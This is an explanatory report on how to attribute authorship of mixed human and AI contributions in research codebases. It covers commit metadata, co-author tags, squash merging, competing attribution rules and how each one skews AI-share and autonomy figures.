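# Attributing Authorship of Mixed Human and AI Contributions in Research Codebases

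## Authorship records and the figures built on them

Authorship attribution in a research codebase means deciding whether a person or an AI system produced each piece of code or research. AI developers publish figures on how much of their code AI writes and how much of their research runs without people, and each figure depends on how the developer counts work that a person and an AI system made together. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites one such figure from Sundar Pichai, who said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and that engineers approve it.

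Much of this mixed work involves coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and can record changes to a codebase to complete a stated task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop around a large language model, an AI system that generates text and code. A program sends the task description to the model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, such as one that searches the code or runs a test, the program carries it out (in some setups after asking the user's permission) and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model replies that the task is complete. Older coding assistants only suggested lines inside an editor and left almost no evidence of their use in the codebase. Agents often leave visible traces because they can submit code themselves.

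### The records of one change

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model trains better with a longer warm-up, the period at the start of training when the size of each update rises from near zero. She asks an agent to make the warm-up length adjustable. The agent reads the relevant files and writes eighty lines, consisting of a function and a test for it. She dislikes how the function behaves when training restarts from a saved state, so she rewrites fifteen of the lines. She then trains the model once with a short warm-up and once with a long one, gets a better result with the long one, and merges the change into the shared codebase.

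The agent's session log, which contains the user's request, the model's replies and each use of a tool, is the fullest record of all this, but it is easy to lose. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores transcripts on the user's own machine for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, while the code stays in the repository indefinitely. OpenAI's Codex links to its logs in its pull requests, but Robbes and colleagues found that the links require a login to OpenAI's servers, so outside researchers cannot read the logs. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that commits by its Copilot agent now carry a permanent link to the full log. Summaries are a poor substitute for the full log. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), developers who had AI write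 readable summaries of session logs found that the summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decision-making.

The next record is the commit, a set of changes to a codebase saved with an author, a date and a message. Git, the most widely used version control system (software that keeps the history of a codebase), stores two names with each commit. Git's *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The names differ when, for example, a maintainer applies a patch that somebody else sent in.

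Git takes the author and committer names from the submitter's own settings. *git author and committer* (2016) shows that anyone can set them with a pair of environment variables, which override the configuration file. An agent that runs on a researcher's laptop and commits through her command line will therefore commit under her name, unless she or the tool's maker has arranged otherwise. Version control records which account submitted a change, but not who composed it. In the project behind *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), which translated a mathematical proof into code that a computer can check, 83.3% of the 2,778 commits have a human account as author, although language-model sessions generated all of them.

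Coding tools also fill in the author field differently. Copilot's agent lists itself as author and the person who set the task as co-author, while Claude Code tends to list the user as author and itself as co-author. Counting only author fields would therefore credit the same work to AI if it was done with Copilot's agent and to a person if it was done with Claude Code.

A commit shows the difference between two versions of the files, but not the steps in between. The history keeps the researcher's fifteen lines separate from the agent's sixty-five if the agent commits its code before she commits her rewrite. If she edits before anything is committed, all eighty lines appear as one block. Programmers interviewed for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) also had trouble telling AI-generated code from their own, and one complained that new AI output appeared among his or her uncommitted lines.

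The researcher opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits, to get the change into the shared codebase. Review usually happens at this point. A pull request has a title, a description and a discussion thread, which can show how much a person corrected the agent. How much of the correction is visible depends on the tool. Codex's workflow favours private revision, whereas Copilot submits a pull request early and people comment on it in the open. Robbes and colleagues report merge rates from October 2025 of 86.6% for pull requests by Codex and 63.2% for those by Copilot, but Copilot's rate rises to 93.1% when drafts are excluded.

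Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied the documentation and legal terms of several coding agents and concluded that approval of a pull request shows only that a party with authority took an action that the platform stores as approval. It does not record what the reviewer understood. This weakness predates agents, and Farrag and Saber cite Bacchelli and Bird's study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, only 14% of which concerned defects. A newer problem is that the approver may not be a person. Documentation for the coding tool Cursor describes a product that evaluates a change itself and stores the result as an approval, so anyone who counts approvals as human review has to check who gave them. *Agentic process evidence* adds that review and approval developed around a human author whom a colleague could question later, which is not possible once an agent's session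 ends.

The last record is the experiment log, which typically holds each training run's settings, commit identifier, and results. In this case it would show that the researcher's account launched two runs with different warm-up lengths, but not whether she or the agent proposed the comparison. Only the session log might show that, and it may be gone after a month.

### Squash merging

A pull request often contains many small commits, some of them false starts. To keep the history readable, many teams use squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one when it enters the shared codebase. GitHub warns in its documentation that this loses information about when each change was made and who authored it.

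Before December 2019, GitHub made whoever opened the pull request the sole author of the squashed commit. It then began crediting every commit author in the pull request as a co-author (*Improved attribution when squashing commits*, 2019). Either rule distorts a count of AI-produced work, because squashing changes the agent's share of commits without changing the code. Suppose the agent made two commits under its own account, the researcher made a third with her rewrite, and she opened the pull request. Before the squash, the agent authored two of the three commits. Under the old rule, the squashed commit names only her, so the agent's share falls to zero. Under the new rule, it names both of them, so a tally that counts every commit naming an agent gives 100%, including her fifteen lines.

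Marks in the text of a commit message can also be lost when a pull request is squashed into one commit. GitHub generates a default message from the pull request's title, its description or the original commits, depending on the repository's settings. The person merging can edit that message, which may delete an agent's tag. Squashing also leaves the original commits' identifiers out of the main history, so an experiment log that cites one of them no longer matches anything there.

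Auditors can recover some of this by comparing one record with another. To test how complete the session records were, *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, calculated the share of agent-attributed commits that fell within two hours of a recorded session. The test covers only commits that somebody had already attributed to an agent, and the study acknowledges that agents may also have produced some of the undeclared commits.

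### Three meanings of authorship

The word "authorship" covers three separate questions of who composed the text, who made the decisions, and who answers for the result. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) separates them using a hypothetical failure. A model writes a division by zero into a university's enrolment program. The developer who requested the feature skims the change and approves it, the program fails, and a student cannot enrol. The model composed the faulty expression, even though the developer approved it, and the developer directed the work. Who should have caught the fault and who must restore the service depend on the duties of the reviewer, the release process and the organisation that runs the program.

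There is some evidence that programmers draw these distinctions themselves. Camargo cites a study by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt the code was less theirs, and credited more of it to AI, as the AI's contribution grew. Their willingness to be accountable for the code in production stayed comparatively stable.

Institutions that accept code care mostly about who is responsible for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off line with which a contributor certifies a submission, and requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* goes further and treats the person directing the work as its author, however much of the code an agent wrote. It does so because the project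 follows NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. If the agent counted as the originator, the person who prompted it could pass as the independent checker.

That rule is sensible for accountability, but it cannot measure automation, because it puts the AI share of every codebase at zero, even one in which no person has typed a line for a year. A count based on who composed the text, meanwhile, gives no information about who made the decisions. In the warm-up example, the agent composed most of the text, while the researcher posed the question, chose the two settings and judged the outcome. A reader who learns that AI wrote 81% of the change could easily assume that it did the same share of the research.

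### AI share and autonomy figures

An attribution rule is the stated test by which someone counts a piece of work as AI-produced or human-produced. The AI share follows from it as a fraction:

AI share = items that the rule labels AI-produced ÷ all items of the same kind in scope

The items may be commits, lines or tasks, and the choice affects the figure. The warm-up change counts as 65 lines out of 80 if the unit is the line, but as all or nothing if the unit is the squashed commit. The figure also depends on which code it covers. A figure for merged code (code accepted into the shared codebase) leaves out any throwaway script the researcher wrote to plot her results.

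An autonomy figure is a number meant to show how much work AI does without people. A common form is:

autonomy figure = AI-produced commits merged without human review ÷ all AI-produced commits

If a codebase has 1,000 merged commits, and the rule labels 600 of them AI-produced, of which 90 were merged without human review, the AI share is 60% and the autonomy figure is 15%. Dividing the 90 by all merged commits gives 9%, which is also defensible but measures the share of all merged commits that were both labeled AI-produced and unreviewed. The attribution rule affects both the numerator and the denominator of the autonomy figure, so a mistake in the rule carries over into the figure.

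Developers, outside evaluators and governments can all use these figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect companies to need them to judge whether human review is keeping pace with AI output, and policymakers to need them to set reporting requirements or decide whether to mandate a minimum level of human involvement. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, suggest tracking how often people review AI work and what fraction of improvements would earn an AI system first authorship. Outsiders currently rely on what companies volunteer, and Toner and colleagues note that a company may share selectively to support a story that attracts investment.

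Undercounting AI work can hide a loss of oversight. Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets, where oversight means both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. When agents commit under researchers' names, code that no person has read closely can appear in the history as human-written. The gap could then widen for months while the published share of AI work stayed flat.

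Errors can also create the appearance of acceleration. If a laboratory starts automatically tagging agent commits, its recorded AI share will jump even though nobody has changed how they work, and an outsider might conclude that AI is taking over the research. That mistake would be serious because experts at the workshop behind Toner and colleagues' report already disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off.

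### Kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence can help establish who produced a piece of work. Co-author tags are lines in a commit message that name an additional author, and many agents add them by default. Telemetry is the usage data a coding tool records automatically, such as lines generated and suggestions accepted. Detectors are programs that try to recognise an agent's commits when no tag is present. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Researchers' own reports are their answers to surveys and interviews about how much they use AI and for what. Task ratings place a piece of work on a scale of automation, such as the research institute Epoch AI's, which runs from 0 (people did not use AI) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement).

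## When a prompted, edited or selected commit counts as AI-produced

Calculating an AI share from this evidence requires choosing an attribution rule first. Five rules cover most of the options, and they give different results for commits to which both a person and an AI system contributed. The following invented codebase has six commits and 1,000 merged lines.

- A: An agent writes 400 lines on request, and a person merges them unread.
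- B: An agent writes 200 lines, and a person rewrites 80 of them before the merge.
- C: A person writes a 100-line change, of which autocomplete supplied 40 lines.
- D: An agent produces eight versions of a 200-line change, and a person picks one.
- E: A person writes a 20-line fix unaided, without which nothing else in the codebase gives correct results.
- F: An agent finds an 80-line file that has gone stale and updates it unprompted.

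The shares below assume that the agent submits A, B, D and F under its own account, with the person's rewrite squashed into B, and that people submit C and E.

| Rule | What counts as AI-produced | Share of lines | Share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI involvement | All of A, B, C, D and F | 98% | 83% |
| Agent made the commit | All of A, B, D and F | 88% | 67% |
| AI-written lines that survive to merge | 400 in A, 120 in B, 40 in C, 200 in D, 80 in F | 84% | – |
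| AI work with no human editing or selection | A and F | 48% | 33% |
| AI chose the task | F | 8% | 17% |

Counting surviving lines gives a share of AI-produced commits only once a threshold is set for how much of a commit AI must have written. The share is 67% if AI must have written more than half of a commit's lines, and 50% if it must have written all of them. The example also takes the 1,000 lines as given, although deciding which code to count is a separate problem.

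### The case for and against each rule

Counting a commit as AI-produced if AI was involved at all removes the need to work out which parts the AI wrote. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only supplied autocompletions. Under this rule, the change counts as AI-produced on either account. The rule also suits anyone who wants to find all the code that might contain an AI system's mistake.

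Its weakness is that slight help counts as much as full authorship. In C, AI gets credit for 60 lines that a person typed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding agent sessions from developers who had opted in to a tool that logs sessions and attributes each committed line to a person or an agent. In 25% of the sessions, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or debugging. All of that code would count as AI-produced. Once most researchers keep an agent open all day, the AI-produced share would be near 100%, whatever the agents were doing.

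Outsiders can count an agent's commits across thousands of projects, because they need only the repositories' own records. In the example, however, this method credits AI with the 80 lines that a person rewrote in B, and a person with the 40 autocompleted lines in C. If a researcher asks an agent to commit code she wrote by hand, the history may even list the agent as the code's author. Git operations made up 12.6% of the prompts in Baumann and colleagues' data.

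Counting AI-written lines that survive to merge comes closest to what most people would understand by "AI wrote 84% of the code". It gives partial credit for B and ignores drafts that nobody kept. But it requires a record of who wrote each line, which most repositories lack. It also treats all lines as equal, so the fix in E counts as 2% of the codebase even though everything else depends on it. Volume is also easy to inflate. The students in *Is This Code Mine?* had to deliver applications of at least 100,000 lines, and the three teams that managed it did so with generated code that their applications never used.

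Anyone measuring survival also has to define it. If a person renames a variable throughout an agent's function, a strict comparison attributes every changed line to that person. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested choices of this kind by tracking, after merge, 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 repositories. Ignoring changes to names, values and formatting altered the size of the differences in survival between agent and human code but never their direction. However, code by the autonomous agent Devin seemed to last a longer or shorter time than human code depending on how they tracked a line through later commits and whether they counted by line or by pull request. Few of these differences were statistically significant once they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together.

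Counting only AI work that nobody edited or selected fits the question of what AI can do alone. But the share is fragile, and would fall from 48% to 8% if a person had changed one character in A. The rule also requires evidence that people did nothing, and a repository can show only that they left no trace. A laboratory that corrects every agent commit would report 0%, while one with the same agents and no reviewers could report close to 100%. The share is also a poor measure of oversight, because A would count the same if someone had read all 400 lines closely and found nothing to change.

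The narrowest rule counts only tasks that AI chose. It singles out AI initiative, which matters to anyone worried about research that proceeds without people. But it leaves out A, so 400 lines that no person has read add nothing to the share. It is also hard to say where a task begins. The agent in F chose the stale file, but somebody gave it access to the codebase and perhaps a standing instruction to keep files current. If that instruction counts as the task, the share drops from 8% to zero.

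### Prompting

Commit A is classified the same way whether the researcher typed "speed up the data loader" or supplied a ten-page specification that named every function, even though the agent settled most of the design in the first case and a person did in the second. The rule about who chose the task does not distinguish the two cases either, because a person chose it in both.

The students in *Is This Code Mine?* wrote prompts with a median length of 15 words, and 13% of the prompts had three words or fewer, such as "continue". Prompt length is a poor guide to how much a person directed the work, however, since a one-word prompt can follow an hour of detailed instruction. A long specification is also weak evidence of human direction, because agents wrote 69% of the specifications in those projects, sometimes from a prompt of a few words.

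Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, try to measure direction separately from typing. They break a conversation into goals, each with a desired outcome and a set of requirements that someone could check. A language model then scores how strongly each action in the conversation influenced each requirement, and these scores add up to a contribution:

speaker's contribution to a requirement = sum of the influence scores of that speaker's actions

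Kim and colleagues total the scores separately for actions that shape goals and actions that carry them out. They also count indirect influence. For example, if the agent's warm-up function fails when training restarts and the researcher responds by requiring that restarts work, the agent would get some credit for that requirement even though the researcher typed it.

In 638 logs of people using chatbots for programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75–89% of the goal-shaping and models did 96–99% of the execution. The AI share of this work would therefore be 11–26% if measured by direction and nearly 100% if measured by execution. Models contributed more to detailed requirements than to overall goals, and in data analysis they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did. Autonomous agents introduced 5.56% of requirements in data analysis, compared with 47.03%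 for chatbots, so a system that acts more independently does not necessarily set more of the direction. Those agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, and newer ones may behave differently.

This method requires the whole conversation, which a repository rarely contains. Robbes and colleagues note that the initial prompt is usually missing unless someone assigned the agent an issue (a written task on GitHub), whose text then serves as the prompt. They add that commits show little about how closely a developer supervised the agent.

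A session that counts as 100% AI-written can still involve a lot of human supervision. In 41.1% of Baumann and colleagues' sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines. Yet users of Claude Code interrupted it or pushed back on about half of their prompts, for example to correct it or report a failure, and they pushed back at a similar rate regardless of who wrote the code. A language model labelled the pushback, and Baumann and colleagues advise against taking such labels at face value.

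### Editing

The number of lines changed can be a poor measure of how much an edit matters. Suppose an agent writes a 200-line evaluation script that tests a model on its training data. A person notices and changes one filename so that the script uses fresh data. AI wrote 99.5% of the lines, but the result would have been worthless without the edit. In B, a person rewrote 80 lines, but may only have renamed the agent's variables to match the project's style.

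Other fields have alternatives to counting lines. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) mentions several measures from machine translation research, including edit distance (the number of changes that turn a draft into the final text), time and mental effort. Edit distance has the same flaw as a line count. Time would be a better measure, since a one-line bug can take an hour to find, but commits do not record how long anyone spent. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a paper on image editing, concludes from earlier studies that people do not judge creative contributions by the amount of activity alone.

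The course in *Is This Code Mine?* required students to add "+ manual" to a commit's agent tag if they had edited the generated code by hand. The mark shows that someone edited the code, but not how much they changed or how important the edits were.

### How often people revise agent work

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 214 of 475 merged Claude Code pull requests (45.1%) changed between submission and merge. They searched GitHub for pull requests from late February to the end of April 2025 whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code", and matched these with pull requests that the same people had made in the same projects without the agent. This left 567 of each kind across 157 projects, and the 475 are the Claude Code pull requests that maintainers merged.

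The study's summary calls these changes human revisions, but the count includes every commit after the first, whoever made it. Claude co-authored 298 of the 873 later commits, spread over 88 of the 214 pull requests. If the co-author tags are complete, people made all the revisions in the other 126, or 27% of all merged pull requests. The count also misses any human editing before the first commit.

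Of the matched human pull requests that maintainers merged, 41.5% also had further commits, and the difference from Claude Code was not statistically significant. Much of the revision may therefore be ordinary code review, though it was often substantial. In the median revised Claude Code pull request, the later commits changed 94.3% as many lines as the first commit. Of the revised pull requests, 47.7% received bug fixes and 23.4% received style changes.

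A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests by five agents in projects with at least 500 GitHub stars. Reviewers had added commits themselves to 7.7%. In another 7.7%, reviewers gave feedback and the agent made the revisions. 79.1% showed neither, and the rest were unclear.

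The rate also varied widely by tool, from 29 of 49 pull requests for Copilot to 1 of 167 for Codex. Private revision by Codex users may explain part of the gap. The sample contained only eight pull requests by Claude Code, too few to show whether Watanabe and colleagues' figure is too high.

The size of the edits varies too. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) reports that a project's core developers made proportionally larger changes to agent pull requests than occasional contributors did, with added lines averaging 55.4% for core developers and 40.4% for occasional contributors. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (2026) looked at 119 documentation files that agents had added text to. People later deleted nothing in 34.5% of the files and more lines than the agent had added in 14.3%, so an average would describe neither group well.

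Agent-written code is still revised after the merge, and whether agents or people do most of this work depends on what counts as a revision. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that, among later pull requests that fixed a specific fault in an agent's merged work, the same agent opened 69.6% and people opened 27.4%. Rahman and colleagues counted every modification to agent code, not only fixes, and found that people made most of them, whichever unit or period they used. A count that stops at the merge leaves out all of this later work, much of which people do.

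### Selection

People also shape agent work by discarding it. In sessions where an agent wrote at least some of the committed code, Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the lines it produced reached a commit. People deleted 29.8%, and either the agent or a person overwrote the remaining 10.8%. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand in case the code had returned in another form, and for 92 of them they found no trace of it in the commit. Discarding was much more common than rewriting, but a count of surviving lines leaves it out.

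How much credit a person deserves for choosing depends on the measure. One measure is the information the choice adds, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight versions, as in D, adds at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is less than the 4.7 bits added by typing one letter chosen at random from the alphabet.

The effect on quality can be far larger. As an illustration, assume that the quality of each version is an independent draw from a normal distribution (the bell curve) and that the person always recognises the best one. The average quality of the best of n versions, in standard deviations above the mean, is then

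E[best of n] = ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a single version scores below x. For eight versions, this comes to about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about 8% of single versions would reach. Three bits of human input can thus turn an average change into an unusually good one.

Real choices will often achieve less. If the correlation between the person's judgement and true quality is only 0.5, the expected gain halves to about 0.7 standard deviations, and if she picks at random there is no expected gain. Versions from the same model may also share the same mistake, which leaves less to choose between. Returns diminish as the number of versions grows. Choosing the best of two gives an average gain of 0.56 standard deviations, and choosing the best of sixteen gives 1.77, only slightly more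 than choosing the best of eight.

An AI share of 100% for D is accurate for the text, but it doesn't show that the agent's typical version was worse than the one in the codebase. Recording how many versions the agent produced and who chose among them would fix this. Sometimes no person chooses, because the agent tests all eight versions and submits the one that passes. Whoever wrote the tests then influenced the outcome without seeing any of the versions. The same questions matter more when researchers choose among experiments.

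Merging is also a form of selection, since a reviewer can accept or reject a pull request. On a strict reading, the rule against human editing or selection would exclude every pull request that a person approved, including A, which nobody read. A looser reading would exclude only those where the reviewer judged the code, but the decision to merge or reject does not by itself show whether the reviewer did so. Of the 353 rejected agent pull requests that Peralta and colleagues examined, only 35.7% had clearly been rejected on their merits. Another 31.2% were rejected for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the rest had no visible reason for rejection.

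### The objection that AI is only a tool

Some people would reject all five rules on the grounds that AI is only a tool and its output belongs to whoever prompted it. A compiler also produces far more text than the programmer types, and nobody lists it as an author.

The objection has some support. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that coding agents' terms of service consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. Kim and colleagues' finding that people do most of the goal-shaping is also consistent with the view that a person is directing a tool.

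But responsibility is separate from contribution, a distinction that *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) also draws. A contract that makes the user responsible for all 400 lines of A doesn't show who designed them.

The comparison with a compiler is also weak. Source code determines what the compiled program will do, but in D, one request produced eight different changes, so the request did not determine how they differed. An agent that closely follows a detailed specification does resemble a compiler, because the specification leaves it fewer decisions. An agent given a 15-word prompt has to make many decisions that the person did not make and may never notice.

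F is even harder for this view, because nobody prompted the agent. Defenders of the view could credit whoever installed the agent, but the same reasoning would make a laboratory's director the author of everything her staff wrote. The person who installed the agent may not have known that the stale file existed.

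## Co-author tags and agent accounts

Counting agent commits from outside a project requires visible marks to search for, and agents leave several kinds. Robbes and colleagues catalogued these marks by reading the agents' documentation, inspecting repositories that use agents, and testing each candidate mark with GitHub searches.

### How a mark gets into the history

An agent that can run commands can also commit, and it usually writes the commit message itself. Many agents then add a co-author tag and leave the developer's name in the author field. If the researcher in the warm-up example had used Claude Code, her commit might look like this:

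```
Author: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Date:   Tue May 12 14:20:07 2026

    Make warm-up length adjustable

    Replace the fixed warm-up period with a setting, and add
    a test for restarting from a saved state.

    Generated by: Claude
    Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

Git treats lines of this form at the end of a commit message as trailers, which programs can read, but they are ordinary text that anyone can type, alter or delete. Some agents add the "Generated by" line as an extra trailer. Neither line shows whether the agent wrote the code, the message or both. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues searched GitHub for the address in the last line and got about 2.7 million matches.

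Other agents, such as Copilot's coding agent, Devin and Google's Jules, can commit under their own accounts, so their names appear in the author field. These accounts do not depend on a developer's local settings. Amplifying's *Methodology*, which explains an index of coding agents' output on public GitHub, therefore treats counts of work done through these accounts as exact and counts based on declared tags as estimates.

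Agents that open pull requests often put their name in the branch, the separate line of development that holds the proposed change. Codex, for example, uses branch names that begin with "codex/". Some agents also add a label to the pull request. These marks belong to the pull request and not to its commits, so they show that an agent was involved but not who wrote each commit. Codex leaves almost no other marks. Robbes and colleagues found about 2.1 million matches for its branch names but only 305 commits with its e-mail address, so searching commits alone would greatly underestimate its use.

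Configuration and instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, show that somebody has set up an agent for the project at least once, but not which commits it made. Some file names are also ambiguous. The agent Aider often reads its instructions from CONVENTIONS.md, a name many projects use for rules meant for people.

Projects can also add their own markers to commits. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, automated repair agents put a marker such as "[claude-review-fix]" in the first line of the commit message. A program counted these markers and stopped the repairs after five in a row. A search for standard co-author tags would miss these markers.

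### Searching for marks

Horikawa and colleagues used co-author tags and author accounts to identify agents' commits in 1,226 established open-source repositories. They counted a commit as Claude Code's if the message contained "Co-Authored-By: Claude", ignoring capitalisation, which varies between agents, and as Copilot's, Cursor's, Devin's or Jules's if the author was the agent's own account. After removing known bots, they labelled a commit human if it had no recognised sign of AI assistance. Of the 2.8 million commits they kept from June 2025 to August 2026, they attributed about 170,000 (6%) to agents, including 141,000 to Claude Code.

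The rules miss some agent commits. Horikawa and colleagues excluded Codex because the rules cannot identify its commits. The rules also don't attribute a commit to Cursor if it lists a developer as author and Cursor only as co-author. The researchers therefore advise treating the agent labels as a lower bound, and the human labels as showing only that the rules found no recognised evidence of an agent.

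Even a longer list of agents would miss some contributions. Amplifying tracks 34 agents but finds no public signal for 12 of them, including Windsurf and Gemini CLI, because they work through the developer's own identity. This result depends on the search method, however, since Robbes and colleagues found about 3,500 matches for "gemini-cli" as an author or co-author. Amplifying also warns that its estimates for agents with millions of tagged items can vary by 30 to 40% between measurements.

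False matches appear to be a smaller problem. Amplifying cites a separate study by Robbes and colleagues in which manual checks found false positive rates of 0.25% to 2%, depending on the type of mark. But that study covers January 2025 to February 2026, before a change to Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, put Copilot's name on work it had not contributed to.

More than 40% of the projects in which Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents had no such traces in their commits. Some of these projects may have set up an agent and never used it. In others, developers may commit the agent's work by hand or turn off its tag. Robbes and colleagues found files instructing agents never to sign a commit.

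Comparing agents by number of commits is also unreliable, because some commit more often than others. Amplifying reports about 3.4 commits per pull request for Jules and about two for Copilot's agent, while Replit's agent saves a checkpoint after every prompt. One agent could make several times as many commits as another for the same amount of work.

### A project where agents made every commit

Analysts can rarely tell how many agent commits their searches have missed, because they do not know the true number. The MIP\* = RE project is unusual because its team states that language-model sessions generated every commit. For a paper released in September 2026, the team audited the project's 2,778 commits up to 24 June. They grouped the names each contributor had used, then checked the author field and the co-author tags for agents.

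| Mark on the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-named account as author | 464 | 16.7% |
| Human account as author, with an agent co-author tag | 324 | 11.7% |
| Human account as author, no agent tag | 1,990 | 71.6% |
| All commits | 2,778 | 100% |

The two kinds of mark together identify 788 commits, or 28.4%. If the team's statement is right, 28.4% is also the sensitivity of the marks, the fraction of AI-produced commits that they identify. An outsider who treated unmarked commits as human would credit people with almost three quarters of the commits.

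Early in the project, the developers ran agents in terminals on their own machines. The agents inherited the developers' Git settings, so the agents' commits were recorded under the developers' names and without a tag. The team set up dedicated bot identities and co-author tags only later. A chart of commits marked as AI work could therefore appear to show AI taking over work it had been doing from the start.

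The same thing happened in code review. Bot accounts posted all 6,426 comments that opened a thread on a particular piece of code. User accounts posted 782 of the 790 replies, but agents working under the developers' credentials wrote all 782. An analyst relying on account type would mistake these replies for people answering automated reviewers and count them as evidence of human oversight.

The people who ran the project say that agents made every commit, but outsiders cannot fully check this. The usage logs record about 30 billion tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which is consistent with very heavy use of agents. But the dated records that the team charts cover only 1 April to 22 May, and the project began on 7 March. Even if people had made 500 of the unmarked commits, only 35% of the agents' commits would have been marked.

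Other projects could have much higher or lower rates. This project used several agents at once and changed its set-up along the way, whereas a team that uses only Claude Code with default settings might tag nearly everything. People still contributed to this project by setting the objectives and deciding what to do when the formal proof and the published one disagreed.

### Pull requests wrongly labelled human

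Missing marks also affect research that compares agents with people. Many studies take their examples from AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests, 6,618 of which are labeled human. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, points out that this label depends on who submitted the pull request, not on who wrote the code. A developer who has an agent write a change and submits it from her own account would count as its human author.

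Ghaleb's later paper *AgenTag* checked those pull requests for explicit agent identifiers. Horikawa and colleagues report that 5.0% of them, about 330, contained one. The dataset's own text could have exposed these errors. The check cannot find agent work whose identifiers were removed or never added, so the true error rate may be higher. An identifier also doesn't prove that an agent wrote most of the change.

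If agents wrote 5% of the pull requests labelled human, most comparisons would change little. Suppose maintainers merge human pull requests 20 percentage points more often than agent ones, and merge the mislabelled ones at the same rate as other agent work. The measured gap would then be 0.95 × 20 = 19 points. If agents wrote half of the pull requests labelled human, the measured gap would be 10 points. Searching for identifiers could not distinguish these two cases.

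### Settings that change the count

A setting often determines whether a commit carries a co-author tag. Claude Code adds one by default, but Horikawa and colleagues, citing Anthropic's settings reference, note that users can replace it with any text. A search for the standard wording would then miss those commits. According to Cursor's help pages, which they also cite, both users and administrators can turn off its tag. One administrator could therefore keep the tag off many developers' future commits.

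Microsoft turned on Copilot co-author tags by default for all users of Visual Studio Code. According to It's FOSS, the setting that adds the tag arrived in version 1.110 in March 2026 and was initially off. A Microsoft product manager then proposed turning it on, and a colleague merged the change on 16 April without a release note. heise online's *WTF* explains that the editor was then meant to add the tag whenever a Copilot feature had contributed to the code, even if it had only completed a line. Some users tried to delete the tag from their commit messages, and one reported that it reappeared after publication.

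According to TechRadar's *That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow*, developers complained that the tag also appeared on their commits when they had not used Copilot and had turned off its chat features. Microsoft reversed the change with version 1.119. Horikawa and colleagues report that the default changed in three consecutive releases.

The invented codebase from the previous section shows how much such settings can change a count. Every row below describes the same six commits and the same 1,000 lines, of which AI wrote 840.

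| Configuration | Marked commits | Share of commits | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits under the person's name without a tag | None | 0% | 0% |
| Agent commits under its own account | A, B, D, F | 67% | 88% |
| Agent has its own account, and the editor tags any use of AI | A, B, C, D, F | 83% | 98% |
| Agent has its own account, and the editor tags every commit | All six | 100% | 100% |

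In the last row, AI gets credit even for E, the 20-line fix that a person wrote unaided. Developers complained about this kind of fault.

### Tags on human work

Tags can give AI too much credit even when the software works as intended. If an editor tags a commit because some of its lines were autocompleted, a count of tagged commits credits AI with the whole change. After a squash merge, one agent tag may cover several people's work.

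AI sometimes writes the commit message for a change that a person made. GitHub (2025) announced that Copilot could suggest commit messages for changes people make in the file editor on its website. A person can correct a number in a configuration file by hand and let Copilot describe the correction. Such commits make it harder to recognise unmarked agent commits by the prose of their messages.

A co-author tag has no field for how much each party contributed, so it looks the same whether the agent wrote one line or the entire change. Git's format would let a project add such a field, but someone would first have to measure the contribution, which requires records of the editing session.

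### Disclosure policies

To avoid depending on each tool's settings, some projects ask contributors to declare AI assistance themselves. The Linux kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants bars agents from adding the sign-off line and calls for a separate "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and model version. This wording avoids calling the AI system an author, but a search limited to co-author tags would miss AI-assisted kernel contributions that follow the policy.

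Compliance is hard to measure. The rate would be:

compliance rate = AI-assisted commits that disclose it ÷ all AI-assisted commits

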